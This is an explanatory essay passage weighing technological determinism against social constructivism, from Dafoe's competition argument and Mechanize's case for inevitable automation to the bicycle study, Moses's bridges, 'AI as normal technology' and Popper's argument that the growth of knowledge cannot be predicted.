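Allan Dafoe made this the centre of a 2015 paper. He had begun a doctorate at Cornell in a department where scholars studied how particular technologies developed, and they told him that nobody serious believed in technological determinism. He thought they were dismissing several different claims at once. Later, as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, he went through the main ones in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

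| Kind of claim | How technology has its effect | Example | Where people still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological politics | Designers build a social aim into a structure | Straight boulevards in Paris, which helped cavalry reach riots | When they design it |
| Technological momentum | Past investment makes a system hard to leave | American cities that depend on cars | Mostly at the start |
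| Unintended consequences | Inventions have effects nobody planned | The Skolt snowmobile, in Winner's account | When they respond to the effects |
| Military-economic adaptationism | Rivals with an advantage convert or displace the rest | Britain's national power grid | Where competition is weak |

The first claim is easy to accept but hardly counts as determinism, since the builders of the boulevards got what they wanted. Historians also generally accept momentum, an idea from the historian Thomas Hughes, though Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate how far early accidents decide which technology wins. Only the last claim offers a reason why societies with very different values would end up alike.

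Dafoe found that scholars who studied individual decisions, as ethnographers do, tended to be constructivists, while those who studied centuries tended to be determinists. He explains this by arguing that each method reveals something real. Historians reading the records of a design find people with ideas and interests arguing about it, and they rarely find wars. Over a thousand years, wars are common and the arguments leave little trace. The pattern might also be a product of the methods, since long-run studies average away the detail in which choices would appear. Dafoe's finding alone does not show which explanation is right.

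Dafoe defended the long view with an analogy about scientists who study waves on water. One group has shown that wind causes waves, and another that thrown rocks do. Then someone who has travelled the world reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The scientists cannot see how the Moon could pull on water, so they wrongly dismiss the idea as "Moon determinism". Dafoe argued that a large pattern can be real before anyone knows what causes it, though he agreed that the missing cause is a challenge.

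The analogy also suits a more moderate view than determinism. The Moon sets the rhythm of the tides nearly everywhere, but their height depends on the shape of the sea. In Canada's Bay of Fundy the water can rise 16 metres, while in most of the Mediterranean it rises less than half a metre. Competition might likewise push most countries to industrialise but still leave large differences in how people live afterwards.

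Dafoe explains social outcomes by selection at several levels. What a few people build in an afternoon depends on their own psychology and ideas, but to spread, it has to fit the culture around them. It also needs resources, which brings it into economic competition, and a community that holds resources needs to be able to defend them. Dafoe puts the natural environment above all these levels, because a society can beat all its rivals and still ruin the land it lives on. Each level limits what can last at the levels below it, so people can be free in everything they do from day to day while very few ways of living survive for centuries.

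The historian Lynn White wrote, in a line that Winner quotes, that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". Dafoe accepted this and added that military and economic competition "forces us through". Farming may be the clearest case of people adopting a technology that was bad for them. Dafoe cites evidence that the typical person's health and welfare fell in the long period between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Competition would explain this better than people simply choosing what was good for them, if farming supported more people on the same land and so let farmers outnumber and displace hunter-gatherers.

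One difficulty is that most adoption happens without any visible defeat. Dafoe's answer is "vicarious selection", a term from the history of aviation. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one aeroplane after another. Governments and firms similarly imagine what rivals would do to them and change course in advance. This is surely often true, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a ministry buys computers because officials fear falling behind, the purchase can be explained by competition, as a determinist would say, or by an ideology about competition, as a constructivist would. Dafoe acknowledged the problem. One way to separate the two explanations would be to check whether organisations that no rival could threaten adopt the same things just as quickly.

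For the same reason, Dafoe looked for cases in which a community had at first done things its own way. British towns long had their own small power stations, which Hughes thought suited the country's tradition of local government, until the extra cost became too great and Britain adopted a national grid. Dafoe dates this change to the Second World War, but Parliament had already created the board in 1926 that built the grid. The earlier date fits the economic half of his theory better than the military half. His main case is Japan, which rejected firearms and most foreign trade for about two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853.

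Japan could do this partly because it was an island. Distance weakens the mechanism, and so does peace. Dafoe thinks that military competition has declined a great deal in modern times and that a more global culture has grown up, which may change what selection favours. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion has little effect on its housing policy. Dafoe replied that claims about national security still move domestic politics, which is right but would explain few decisions about housing. The mechanism is also weaker when the advantage is small, as the arithmetic of 2 and 20 per cent suggests, and if two arrangements work equally well, competition favours neither. A world government, or a treaty that rivals could check and enforce, would remove much of the military pressure.

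### The tech tree and full automation

In the boldest recent statement of determinism, *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity is less like a ship's captain than like a stream running down into a valley. They founded Mechanize, a company that sells automation, and they close the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". This does not make their argument wrong, but they have a business interest in its conclusion that holding back would achieve nothing.

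1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, and nature, not people, fixes the dependencies. "The tech tree is discovered, not forged."
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do.
3. Problems often have only one efficient solution, so separate societies arrive at similar technologies and similar institutions, as the Aztecs and the Spanish did.
4. People can give up a technology that has good substitutes or pays off slowly. They cannot give up one that brings quick, overwhelming and unique advantages.
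5. AI that replaces workers entirely will bring such advantages, and AI that only assists them will not.
6. Therefore full automation will come, and people can affect only when.

The first premise is Heilbroner's argument and has the same gap, because dependencies between technologies rule out some orders of discovery but leave others open. The second premise fills part of the gap. As evidence from AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenues of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train a system like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Dafoe argues similarly that researchers had the basic ideas for neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful, and that if nobody had thought of them by then, computers would soon have been cheap enough for any doctoral student to stumble on them. So a breakthrough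 should come between the time its prerequisites become affordable and the time they become so cheap that somebody is nearly sure to find it. This is a good argument for inventions that many people want and can afford to try, but it is weaker for those that take a government's budget, since few actors can attempt them and each can decide not to.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Barnett and colleagues use to explain apparent counterexamples. The United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but coal and gas do the same job. Countries have refused to clone people, but cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and efforts to limit their spread failed, they say. They also mention the American government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years as the software spread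 over the internet.

The distinction is reasonable and fits Dafoe's mechanism, but it could become circular. If every technology that people gave up is judged afterwards not to have been advantageous enough, no case can count against the premise. Avoiding this requires measuring the advantage independently, before knowing whether a ban succeeded. Even nuclear weapons are an awkward example by that test, because they give an enormous and immediate military advantage, yet only nine states have them, and several others that could have built them have chosen not to.

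Barnett and colleagues support the fifth premise with the example of cleaning rooms. Someone has to be there to use a vacuum cleaner, so cleaning a thousand rooms takes many people, whereas a thousand robots can do it with nobody present. More generally, if one step in a job needs a person, output can grow no faster than the supply of people for that step. This is a strong reason to expect automation where customers care only about the result, but a weaker one where they are paying for the person. Many people would rather see a human actor on the stage, or want a human judge to decide their case, and a machine that did the job equally well would not give them what they want. It is uncertain how large a part of an automated economy such jobs would be, but "virtually all" allows for some exceptions.

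### From a technology to a society

Even if the whole argument is right and machines end up doing nearly all the work, very little follows about who would own them. A few thousand shareholders might own them while everyone else lived on charity. A state might own them and pay each citizen an income, or pension funds might own them, making most people small owners. All three societies would have the same technology, but almost everyone would care which one they lived in.

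Barnett and colleagues give little argument for this step. Their third premise covers social structures as well as machines. As evidence, they note that Aztec Mexico and Spain both had monarchs, nobles, bureaucracies and standing armies, but both were farming societies that needed people to grow food and to fight. In a fully automated economy, rulers would need people for neither, so the reasons that once favoured one kind of society over another might no longer apply.

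A determinist can still argue that technology shapes society through competition. If countries with one form of ownership grew faster or fought better, that form would tend to spread. But this argument applies only to social outcomes that affect how well a society competes. Refusing to use the machines at all would plausibly put a country at a large disadvantage. How a country divides the income from them might make very little difference, especially if the people who receive it no longer do any work that it could encourage or discourage. In that case competition would lead countries to automate but leave politics to decide what life with automation is like, and Heilbroner's capitalist and commissar would both still be possible.

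Competition might also decide how much countries spend on their citizens' welfare. A country that spent half its output on its citizens' comfort would have less to invest in machines than a rival that spent almost nothing on it. If each country's investment kept producing growth at the same rate, the rival would pull ahead, as in the earlier calculation. This would be an unpleasant kind of determinism, because welfare itself would be a handicap. However, it requires that rivals be free to exploit their lead, and the conditions that weaken Dafoe's mechanism would weaken this one too.

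### Smooth curves and eventual completion

Vinge thought competition made the singularity certain and the world after it unknowable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew nearly the opposite lesson about prediction. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how many calculations a second people could buy for a fixed sum, from the electromechanical machines of around 1900, through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors, to integrated circuits. Each kind of device improved slowly, then quickly, until it reached its limits and another replaced it. The combined curve stayed smooth through two world wars and the Great Depression. Kurzweil argued that this happened because each generation of tools helps people build the next.

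He dated the singularity to 2045 by extending such curves. He estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so 10 billion brains do about 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent $1 trillion a year on computing, it would add a billion times the capacity of all human brains each year.

If technology advances regardless of what anybody decides, forecasters can ignore people's decisions, so determinism makes the future easier to predict. Kurzweil compared technology to a gas, whose pressure is easy to calculate even though nobody can follow a single molecule. A casino owner relies on the same reasoning, which works only if the separate pieces of luck are mostly independent. Thousands of research projects may succeed or fail separately, but a war over Taiwan, where one company makes most of the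 world's advanced chips, would affect nearly all of them at once.

The forecast also gives a quantity, the amount of computing in 2045, and does not depend on what the computers do or who controls them. Kurzweil went on to describe life in the 2040s in some detail, but those descriptions are his guesses about people and institutions, and the smoothness of the curve does not support them. Dafoe also finds the regular growth in transistor density astonishing, but he did not think such trends were sufficient evidence for a theory of history.

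Bostrom has proposed a weaker principle, the technological completion conjecture, which does not predict dates. He conjectures that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasoned that even if a society neglects one line of research, its instruments and general knowledge will keep improving until a small effort is enough to reach the neglected capability, or people come upon it by another route.

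Bostrom's conjecture is a more careful form of the autonomy thesis than Mechanize's. Barnett and colleagues expect roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose now. Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities, such as flying between continents, rather than particular devices, and it allows research policy to change the order and timing. It could still be false if some possible technology were too difficult to develop even with endless effort, or if people refused one technology forever while developing all the others.

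The proviso matters because development would stop if humanity died out, or if a world government banned research and could enforce the ban indefinitely. The conjecture therefore implies that permanently avoiding a technology would take either a general halt to development or a refusal that never lapsed, but it does not establish that any given technology will come. Because "eventually" has no deadline, the conjecture is also of little use for predicting the next fifty years.

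Even if technology and competition decide social outcomes, the order in which capabilities arrive can matter to the people alive at the time. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which somebody could have invented before the car but came decades after it. Two societies could end up with the same cars and seatbelts, but many more people would have died in crashes in the one that got seatbelts later.

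## The case that societies shape technology and its effects

Constructivists prefer to start their account of the bicycle in the 1880s, when people did not know which design would become standard. Now that almost every bicycle has a chain and two wheels of the same size, that design can easily seem inevitable.

### The bicycle

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published the founding case study, *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, in 1984. They started by identifying "relevant social groups", sets of people who see a device in the same way, whether or not they belong to any organisation.

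The usual bicycle around 1880 was the high-wheeler, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn moved the rider forward by one wheel circumference, about 3.2 metres for a 40-inch wheel and 4.5 metres for a 56-inch one. A faster bicycle therefore had to be taller. Most riders were young men with money and nerve who cycled for sport. Women were supposed to ride tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that bicycling was not sinful in itself, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Older men worried about falling, because a stone in the road could throw the rider over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker also included people who hated cyclists among the groups they considered. Some of these people threw stones at cyclists or pushed sticks into their wheels.

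These groups saw the same machine differently, and their views affected what manufacturers built. Pinch and Bijker called this "interpretive flexibility". Sportsmen saw the high-wheeler as fast and requiring courage, so their suppliers made the front wheel even bigger. Women and older men saw it as dangerous, so other makers lowered the wheel or moved the saddle back. Several of these designs were on sale at the same time. One of them, Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, had fairly low wheels and a chain to the rear wheel. It failed commercially, although it looks like the ancestor of the modern bicycle and traditional histories treat it that way.

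A group reaches "closure" when it considers its problem solved and stops arguing. Sometimes an advertiser simply declares the problem solved. The makers of the Facile, a somewhat lower high-wheeler, promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its rider still sat too high and too far forward. The air tyre was accepted because it solved a different problem from the one John Dunlop had in mind. He intended it to reduce vibration, which did not bother sportsmen on large wheels. Engineers expected it to slip on mud, the public laughed at it, and one reviewer thought its ugliness alone would keep it out of general use. Then cyclists with air tyres began to win races, and soon every serious racer used them to go as fast as possible. By 1898 everyone understood "safety bicycle" to mean low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres.

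Closure can also be reversed. The mountain bike, which Rosen studied in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, began in the 1970s when Californians rebuilt old bicycles to ride down dirt tracks.

The study is good evidence that the bicycle did not develop in a straight line. It is weaker evidence that social groups decided the result, because the safety bicycle had real technical advantages. Its chain turned the wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, so a 28-inch wheel went as far per turn as a 56-inch wheel without a chain, and riders no longer had to choose between speed and safety. Air tyres were also faster. Pinch and Bijker replied that cyclists could have valued speed less, or denied that a race track was a fair test of it. That is true, but a bicycle that satisfied nearly everyone was always likely to do well. Nick Clayton, a historian of cycling, also criticised the study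 in 2002 for relying on unreliable older histories.

In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, Brey classes Pinch and Bijker's approach as "strong" constructivism because it rules out explaining a device's success by its actual properties. "Mild" constructivists accept that devices have properties and effects, but think these depend heavily on the social setting. The mild version fits the bicycle better, because a tyre's success depended on how fast it physically was as well as on racing cyclists' decision that speed mattered.

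### Objections to determinism

Constructivists also have more general objections to determinism that don't depend on the bicycle study. The simplest is that technology is not an agent. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticises the US senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI as an independent force acting on Americans. It argues that people who think of AI this way look for "guardrails" against it when they could be deciding what kind of AI to build. The criticism of Sanders's language is fair, but something can constrain people without being an agent, as a river limits where a town can build. The only agents in Dafoe's theory are people under pressure from rivals. The objection is useful mainly because determinists have to answer it by saying which people will act, and why.

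A more substantial objection is that technical facts usually leave several workable designs open. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002), describe this as part of interpretive flexibility, the idea that design is an open process that can end in different ways. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) gives the example of the household refrigerator, which has an electric motor because the electricity industry influenced what people bought decades ago. Americans could buy gas refrigerators from the 1920s. These used a small flame to drive the coolant around a sealed circuit, and they were silent because they had no motor.

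Nothing in physics ruled out gas refrigerators. If several designs are possible, the autonomy thesis is false at the level of particular designs. The social-effects thesis is weakened only if those designs would have led to different ways of life, but a gas refrigerator would have kept milk fresh for just as long, and the family would have gone shopping about as often.

Cases in which the same device has different effects under different institutions challenge technological determinism more directly. The historian David Noble found one in machine tools that cut metal automatically by following a program. American managers generally gave the programming to office staff, which took much of the skill out of the machinists' work. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, machinists using much the same machines edited the programs themselves.

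A determinist can ask how long such a difference would last. If the Norwegian arrangement made parts more expensive and the factory had to compete with American ones, the factory might have had to change the arrangement. If the arrangement worked equally well, competition would not have forced a change, and the factory had a real choice. Noble's case therefore refutes the claim that the machine alone determines the job, but not the claim that the machine and competition together do.

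### What efficiency counts

Determinists often argue that competition selects the most efficient technology. Feenberg objects in *Critical Constructivism* that efficiency is not neutral, because someone has to decide which costs and benefits to count.

Suppose a mill can make cloth for £10 a roll if it dumps its dye in the river, which does £3 of damage downstream. With a treatment tank, it can make the cloth for £11 and do no damage. Dumping is £1 a roll cheaper for the owner but £2 more expensive for the town as a whole, because the full cost is £13 rather than £11. The law decides whether the mill has to count the damage as part of its costs.

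Feenberg, a philosopher who draws on Marx, thinks modern industry mostly uses the owner's calculation. Managers have what he calls "operational autonomy", meaning they can choose machines without consulting the workers or neighbours affected, as long as they meet their financial targets. When the public objects and wins, its demand becomes part of the technical specification, or "technical code", and later engineers may forget that it was political. In other work he used the example of steamboat boilers, which killed thousands of Americans before Congress set safety standards in 1852. A modern engineer would simply think that a boiler that met no such standards was badly made.

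This also gives Feenberg an answer to Heilbroner, who had pointed out that Soviet factories needed managers and supervisors just as capitalist ones did. Feenberg argues that they were alike because the Soviet Union imported Western machines and methods, which owners had developed partly to control workers with no stake in the firm. That is plausible but would be hard to test, since every country that industrialised after Britain could copy earlier ones. It also leaves open why a revolutionary government wanted these methods. Soviet leaders were rushing to catch up with hostile powers, which is the kind of pressure Dafoe describes.

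The argument about efficiency has two limits. First, if one design is at least as good as another by every standard anyone cares about, and better by some, it is the better choice however people weigh the standards. In computers, transistors were smaller, cooler, more reliable and eventually cheaper than vacuum tubes, so the weighting hardly mattered. Second, where the standards do conflict, a community may be unable to act on its choice alone. A mill that pays for a treatment tank may lose its customers to one in the next country that does not, so people in both countries may have to make the choice together.

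### Bridges and politics

Langdon Winner, whose account of "drift" fits determinism quite well, also helped show how much depends on design. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, he argued that people can build a political decision into a structure, which may then enforce it for generations.

Winner's best-known example was Robert Moses, who controlled the building of parks and parkways around New York for decades. Winner wrote that Moses had about two hundred overpasses on Long Island built too low for buses, which were twelve feet tall. Some overpasses had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Poor and black New Yorkers, who often had no car, would have had trouble reaching Jones Beach, the public park Moses had created. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and Caro heard it from an aide, who said Moses wanted a barrier harder to remove than a law.

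The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed the story in 1999. He pointed out that the state already banned buses and lorries from its parkways, so the bridges excluded nobody the law allowed in, and that other roads led to the beach. In the same year Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper produced a timetable of buses to Jones Beach and treated the story as an urban legend. But in 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella compared the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on similar parkways nearby and found them about a foot lower on average. This fits the aide's account, though Moses could have had other reasons for low bridges, such as cost.

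The evidence about what Moses intended is therefore mixed, and the evidence that he kept people off the beach is weak, but Winner's general point does not depend on either claim. Even if the state had lifted its ban, a twelve-foot bus would not have fitted under a nine-foot arch. This physical limit is hard to reconcile with the argument, which Brey attributes to the anthropologist Bryan Pfaffenberger, that artefacts have no politics of their own and get their political effects from the way people talk about them. How much the limit mattered would have depended on who owned cars and where else the buses could go.

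Winner also argued that some technologies need a particular kind of authority. His clearest example was the atomic bomb, which could not be kept safely without a strict chain of command. This is a convincing claim about the social effects of one technology, but it applies only to the people in charge of the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union had very different governments, though both kept their nuclear weapons under a strict chain of command.

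### Technological momentum

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electricity networks, took a position between determinism and constructivism, which he called technological momentum. He thought society shapes a technical system more when the system is young, and the system shapes society more once it is large. By then it includes factories, laws, trained workers and investors, and many of those workers and investors would lose out if it changed.

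In a 1969 paper, Hughes traced technological momentum through the German chemical industry. The firm BASF learned before the First World War to make ammonia from hydrogen at very high pressure. This left it with expensive plants and engineers with rare skills, so it looked for other uses for high-pressure hydrogen. It made methanol and then, as part of the larger company IG Farben, petrol from coal. The petrol cost far more than imported fuel, but in December 1933 the new Nazi government, which wanted Germany to have its own fuel, guaranteed the company a price. Hughes thought the investment helped explain why the company came to terms with the regime, though he did not think it had left the company no alternative.

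Some constructivists accept a very similar view. Brey quotes Bijker's later view that after closure, when groups have invested heavily in an artefact, it may seem to determine social development. On this account, determinists and constructivists can both be right about the same technology at different times.

One problem is that nobody has a good way to measure momentum in advance. American streetcar systems had rails, power stations, staff and millions of passengers in 1920, and most had gone by 1960. If historians attribute momentum only to systems that survived, the theory explains nothing. A second, practical problem is one David Collingridge observed in 1980: people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. If Hughes was right, foresight would be most valuable while a technology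 is new, which is also when it is hardest to get.

### Answers to singularity talk

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that could copy themselves and escape human control, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. John Seely Brown, who had run the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, a historian, replied that Joy had projected the technologies' development without accounting for society. They argued that technology and society develop together, each speeding up and holding back the other.

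Their best evidence was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable only a year or so earlier but then met resistance from protesters, shoppers and regulators. They also noted that nanotechnology of the kind Joy feared was still at the design stage, and that robots lacked the social life through which people learn.

Their argument about robots is weaker now, since machines learn a great deal from what people write and can work alongside them. The argument about food has turned out half right. European farmers still grow hardly any genetically modified crops, but by 2019 farmers worldwide, mostly in the Americas, planted about 190 million hectares of them. Societies shaped the outcome differently in different places, and opposition in Europe did not stop the technology elsewhere. This refutes a forecast that everyone will eat the same modified food, but it should not reassure people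 who fear a self-copying machine, because one careless country might be enough to cause the disaster they fear.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised the form of such forecasts. "If and Then", his 2007 article, described arguments that begin with a mere possibility and end with an urgent demand. For example, if machines could read thoughts, people would need new rights to mental privacy, so lawmakers should start work on those rights. By its conclusion, the argument treats the possibility as a fact. Suppose the machine has a 2 per cent chance of being built and, if built, a 50 per cent chance of threatening privacy. The chance of the threat is then 1 per cent, but people discuss it as if it were close to 50 per cent. Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource and thought such arguments wasted it on imaginary problems instead of real ones.

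Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied in 2008 that refusing to discuss speculative cases could also waste that resource, since some of them may matter a lot. A 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe can deserve more attention than an inconvenience that is certain. This is a good reply, but it requires estimating how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and Nordmann had complained that people were skipping that step.

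Nordmann had already helped to write an alternative to the American report on converging technologies. In 2004 he was rapporteur for an expert group that wrote *Converging Technologies: Shaping the Future of European Societies* to advise the European Commission. The group defined converging technologies as ones that enable each other in pursuit of a common goal. On this definition, convergence requires somebody to choose a goal, such as treating obesity, and then bring together the fields that might help, including the social sciences.

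A common goal would leave far fewer combinations to consider. Researchers who want to treat obesity, for example, can ignore most of the 1,013 ways to combine ten fields. Governments also have a lot of influence over the goals of research they pay for. But a definition cannot prevent people from combining technologies for a purpose the group never considered, or from discovering a combination by accident. The report is a reasonable plan for public research, but it is not evidence that anyone controls convergence as a whole.

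### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest recent case that institutions will set the pace of change. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor mean "normal" as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a recommendation about how to treat it.

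"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a code editor with AI in it (an example from Narayanan's slides). People then begin to use the products, and during diffusion, firms, professions and laws adapt to them. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A model that answers most questions correctly may still be too unreliable for a product, and a hospital may be unable to use a good product until it has retrained its staff or a regulator has given approval. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1890s, but productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, when owners had rebuilt their factories around them.

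Suppose a technology takes one year to invent, two to turn into products and twenty to spread through institutions. If AI made the first two stages ten times faster, the total would fall only from 23 years to 20.3. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so individuals and governments can influence the results at many points along the long path from capability to impact.

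This makes constructivism more compatible with forecasting than it might seem. If the outcome depends on what many groups decide, its details are hard to predict. But if those groups are slow, a forecaster can be fairly confident that the next few years will resemble the last few. Narayanan and Kapoor have a prediction horizon too. They describe a world with advanced AI but decline to look beyond it, because they think people will be better able to anticipate the next stage once they get there.

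Their view has become more explicitly conditional. In the abstract of a May 2026 talk, published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Narayanan wrote that the automation of most cognitive work was a possibility "worth taking seriously", though he still expected the effects to take decades. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework was correct and useful unless there was some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He added that he was not very worried about this.

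This is a large condition, because Vinge's main claim was that such a discontinuity would come. The theory is also weakest on this point, because a company that uses its own model to do AI research does not need to persuade any hospital, court or school to change. It can deploy the model to a few hundred employees in an afternoon. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, though such findings can go out of date within months.

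Institutions may not stay slow either. The twenty years in the example is how long existing organisations need to reorganise. New firms that rely on AI from the start don't need to reorganise, and they could replace the old ones sooner if they are much cheaper to run. This depends on the industry. A new software company can open quickly, but a new hospital needs doctors, a building and a licence.

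Risks can also come from a few users. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) responded to a critic who agreed that AI's effect on the economy looked normal so far, but thought its dangers in hacking and biology justified restrictions on what companies could release. They preferred to make society more resilient through ordinary policy. That may be the better approach, but the critic is right to separate these dangers from economic effects, because raising productivity takes thousands of firms, while releasing a virus might take only one group.

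*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another doubt, about whether "normal" is the right word for a gradual path to machines that could replace people in much of what they do. The objection is partly about wording, but it also makes the serious point that slow change can be very large. A society that took forty years to automate most work might end up as unfamiliar as one that took four, though it would have had more time to decide what it wanted.

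### Consequences and constraints

Winner became one of constructivism's sharpest critics. In his 1993 article "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty", he complained that constructivists explained where technologies came from but neglected how those technologies affected people. According to Brey's summary, Winner also thought constructivists overlooked groups with no say in the design, ignored deeper cultural and economic causes, and refused to make moral judgements.

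Brey considered most of this a complaint about scope, since a scholar who explains the design of a bicycle is not obliged to study its effects. He also reported that constructivists had begun to fill the gaps. But scope matters to anyone who wants to know what society will be like after a new technology arrives. Pinch and Bijker's account ends in 1898, when bicycles were becoming cheap enough to change how far ordinary people could live from their work. They explain why bicycles came to have low wheels but write very little about this effect.

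In *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, Hess (2015) finds two common faults in technological determinism: treating technology as the only cause of social change, and treating it as something that comes from outside society. He agrees with Winner that scholars can correct both faults while still recognizing that technical change has important social effects.

A determinist can also accept nearly every constructivist case study and reply that people can change the details of a technology but not the large outcomes. On this view, refrigerators might have run on gas, but households would still have had them. Dafoe's point about scale suggests the same thing, since the freedom that historians find in a design office may make no difference over a century. Studies like the one of the bicycle show that the details were open, but no number of them could show that the large outcomes were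 open too.

But what counts as a detail depends on how specific the question is, and determinists should have to settle that before they know the answer. In 1900 American manufacturers built about 1,700 steam cars, 1,600 electric cars and 900 petrol cars. Somebody who predicted only that cars would spread could have called the type of engine a detail, but it was not a detail to the countries that later grew rich from oil or fought over it. It is uncertain whether Americans could have chosen differently, because the batteries of 1900 were heavy and took hours to charge.

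## The case that new knowledge cannot be predicted

A better battery might have saved the early electric car, but nobody in 1900 could have described how one would work. A chemist who could describe it in enough detail would already have invented it. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that the course of history is unpredictable for this kind of reason.

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that social scientists should mainly try to predict history, and that they can do so by discovering its laws or trends. He considered Marx a leading example. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he had argued only that historicism was a fruitless method. In a preface dated July 1957, which also opens the Spanish edition, *La miseria del historicismo* (Popper, 1972), he claimed to have refuted it by logic alone:

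1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history, comparable to theoretical physics, on which to base historical predictions.
5. So the main aim of historicism is misconceived, and historicism collapses.

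Popper remarked that even people who regard ideas as a by-product of material conditions have to accept the argument's first step. Marxists who share Shaw's reading of Marx accept it readily, since they count knowledge among the productive forces. The argument therefore casts doubt on a determinist's forecasts even if determinism is true.

The argument depends on the claim that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow. Popper found this claim convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

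Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the claim is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things people will know later but do not know now, then nobody knows any of it now. Similarly, students cannot know the answers to exam questions they don't know the answers to, but that doesn't mean the exam contains any such questions. The objection is correct but does little to weaken Popper's argument, because he made the claim conditional on knowledge continuing to grow, and his critic also thinks, based on past experience, that future discoveries will probably affect history.

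### The invention of the wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave an example he credited to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age discuss the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody is going to invent it in the future.

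MacIntyre applied this argument only to radically new concepts. Jules Verne could write about flying machines before anyone had built an aeroplane because the idea combines two familiar ones, a bird and a machine. But almost any invention looks like a combination of older things in hindsight. Even a wheel resembles a slice of a rolling log. MacIntyre gave no test to tell in advance which inventions will need a radically new concept.

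People can also describe an invention before anyone builds it. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in the 1830s, about a century before anyone built one. In that time, anyone who understood the design could have tried to forecast when a working machine would appear.

MacIntyre's second argument was based on a theorem that the logician Alonzo Church proved in 1936. Church showed that no mechanical procedure can sort all mathematical statements into those that have a proof and those that do not. MacIntyre concluded that no computer could predict which unproved statements mathematicians would prove in the next ten years. This does not follow, because the computer could identify those statements without being able to sort all the others. Mathematicians can write out only proofs of limited length in ten years, and a computer with enough time could in principle check every proof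 up to that length. But a computer that found a proof this way would have made the discovery instead of predicting it, which is Popper's point again.

### Predicting one's own results

Popper did not consider his remark about today and tomorrow a proof. He offered a separate proof, published in full in *The Open Universe* (1982), that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Any attempt produces the answer only after the event.

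Suppose a computer will print the solution to a problem at noon. If it works out at eleven what it will print, it already has the solution, and the printout contains nothing new. At eleven it could still predict that it would finish by noon, or that the solution would have fewer than ten digits, because neither prediction contains the solution.

Popper extended the proof to "societies" of predictors. Otherwise a society might be able to predict its own discoveries by having one research institute predict those of another. Since both institutes belong to the same society, a successful prediction would mean that the society already had the discovery.

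The biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books in 1983 and found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. He had already rejected the idea of a perfect predictor for a different reason, which was that no calculator smaller than the universe could hold all the information it would need.

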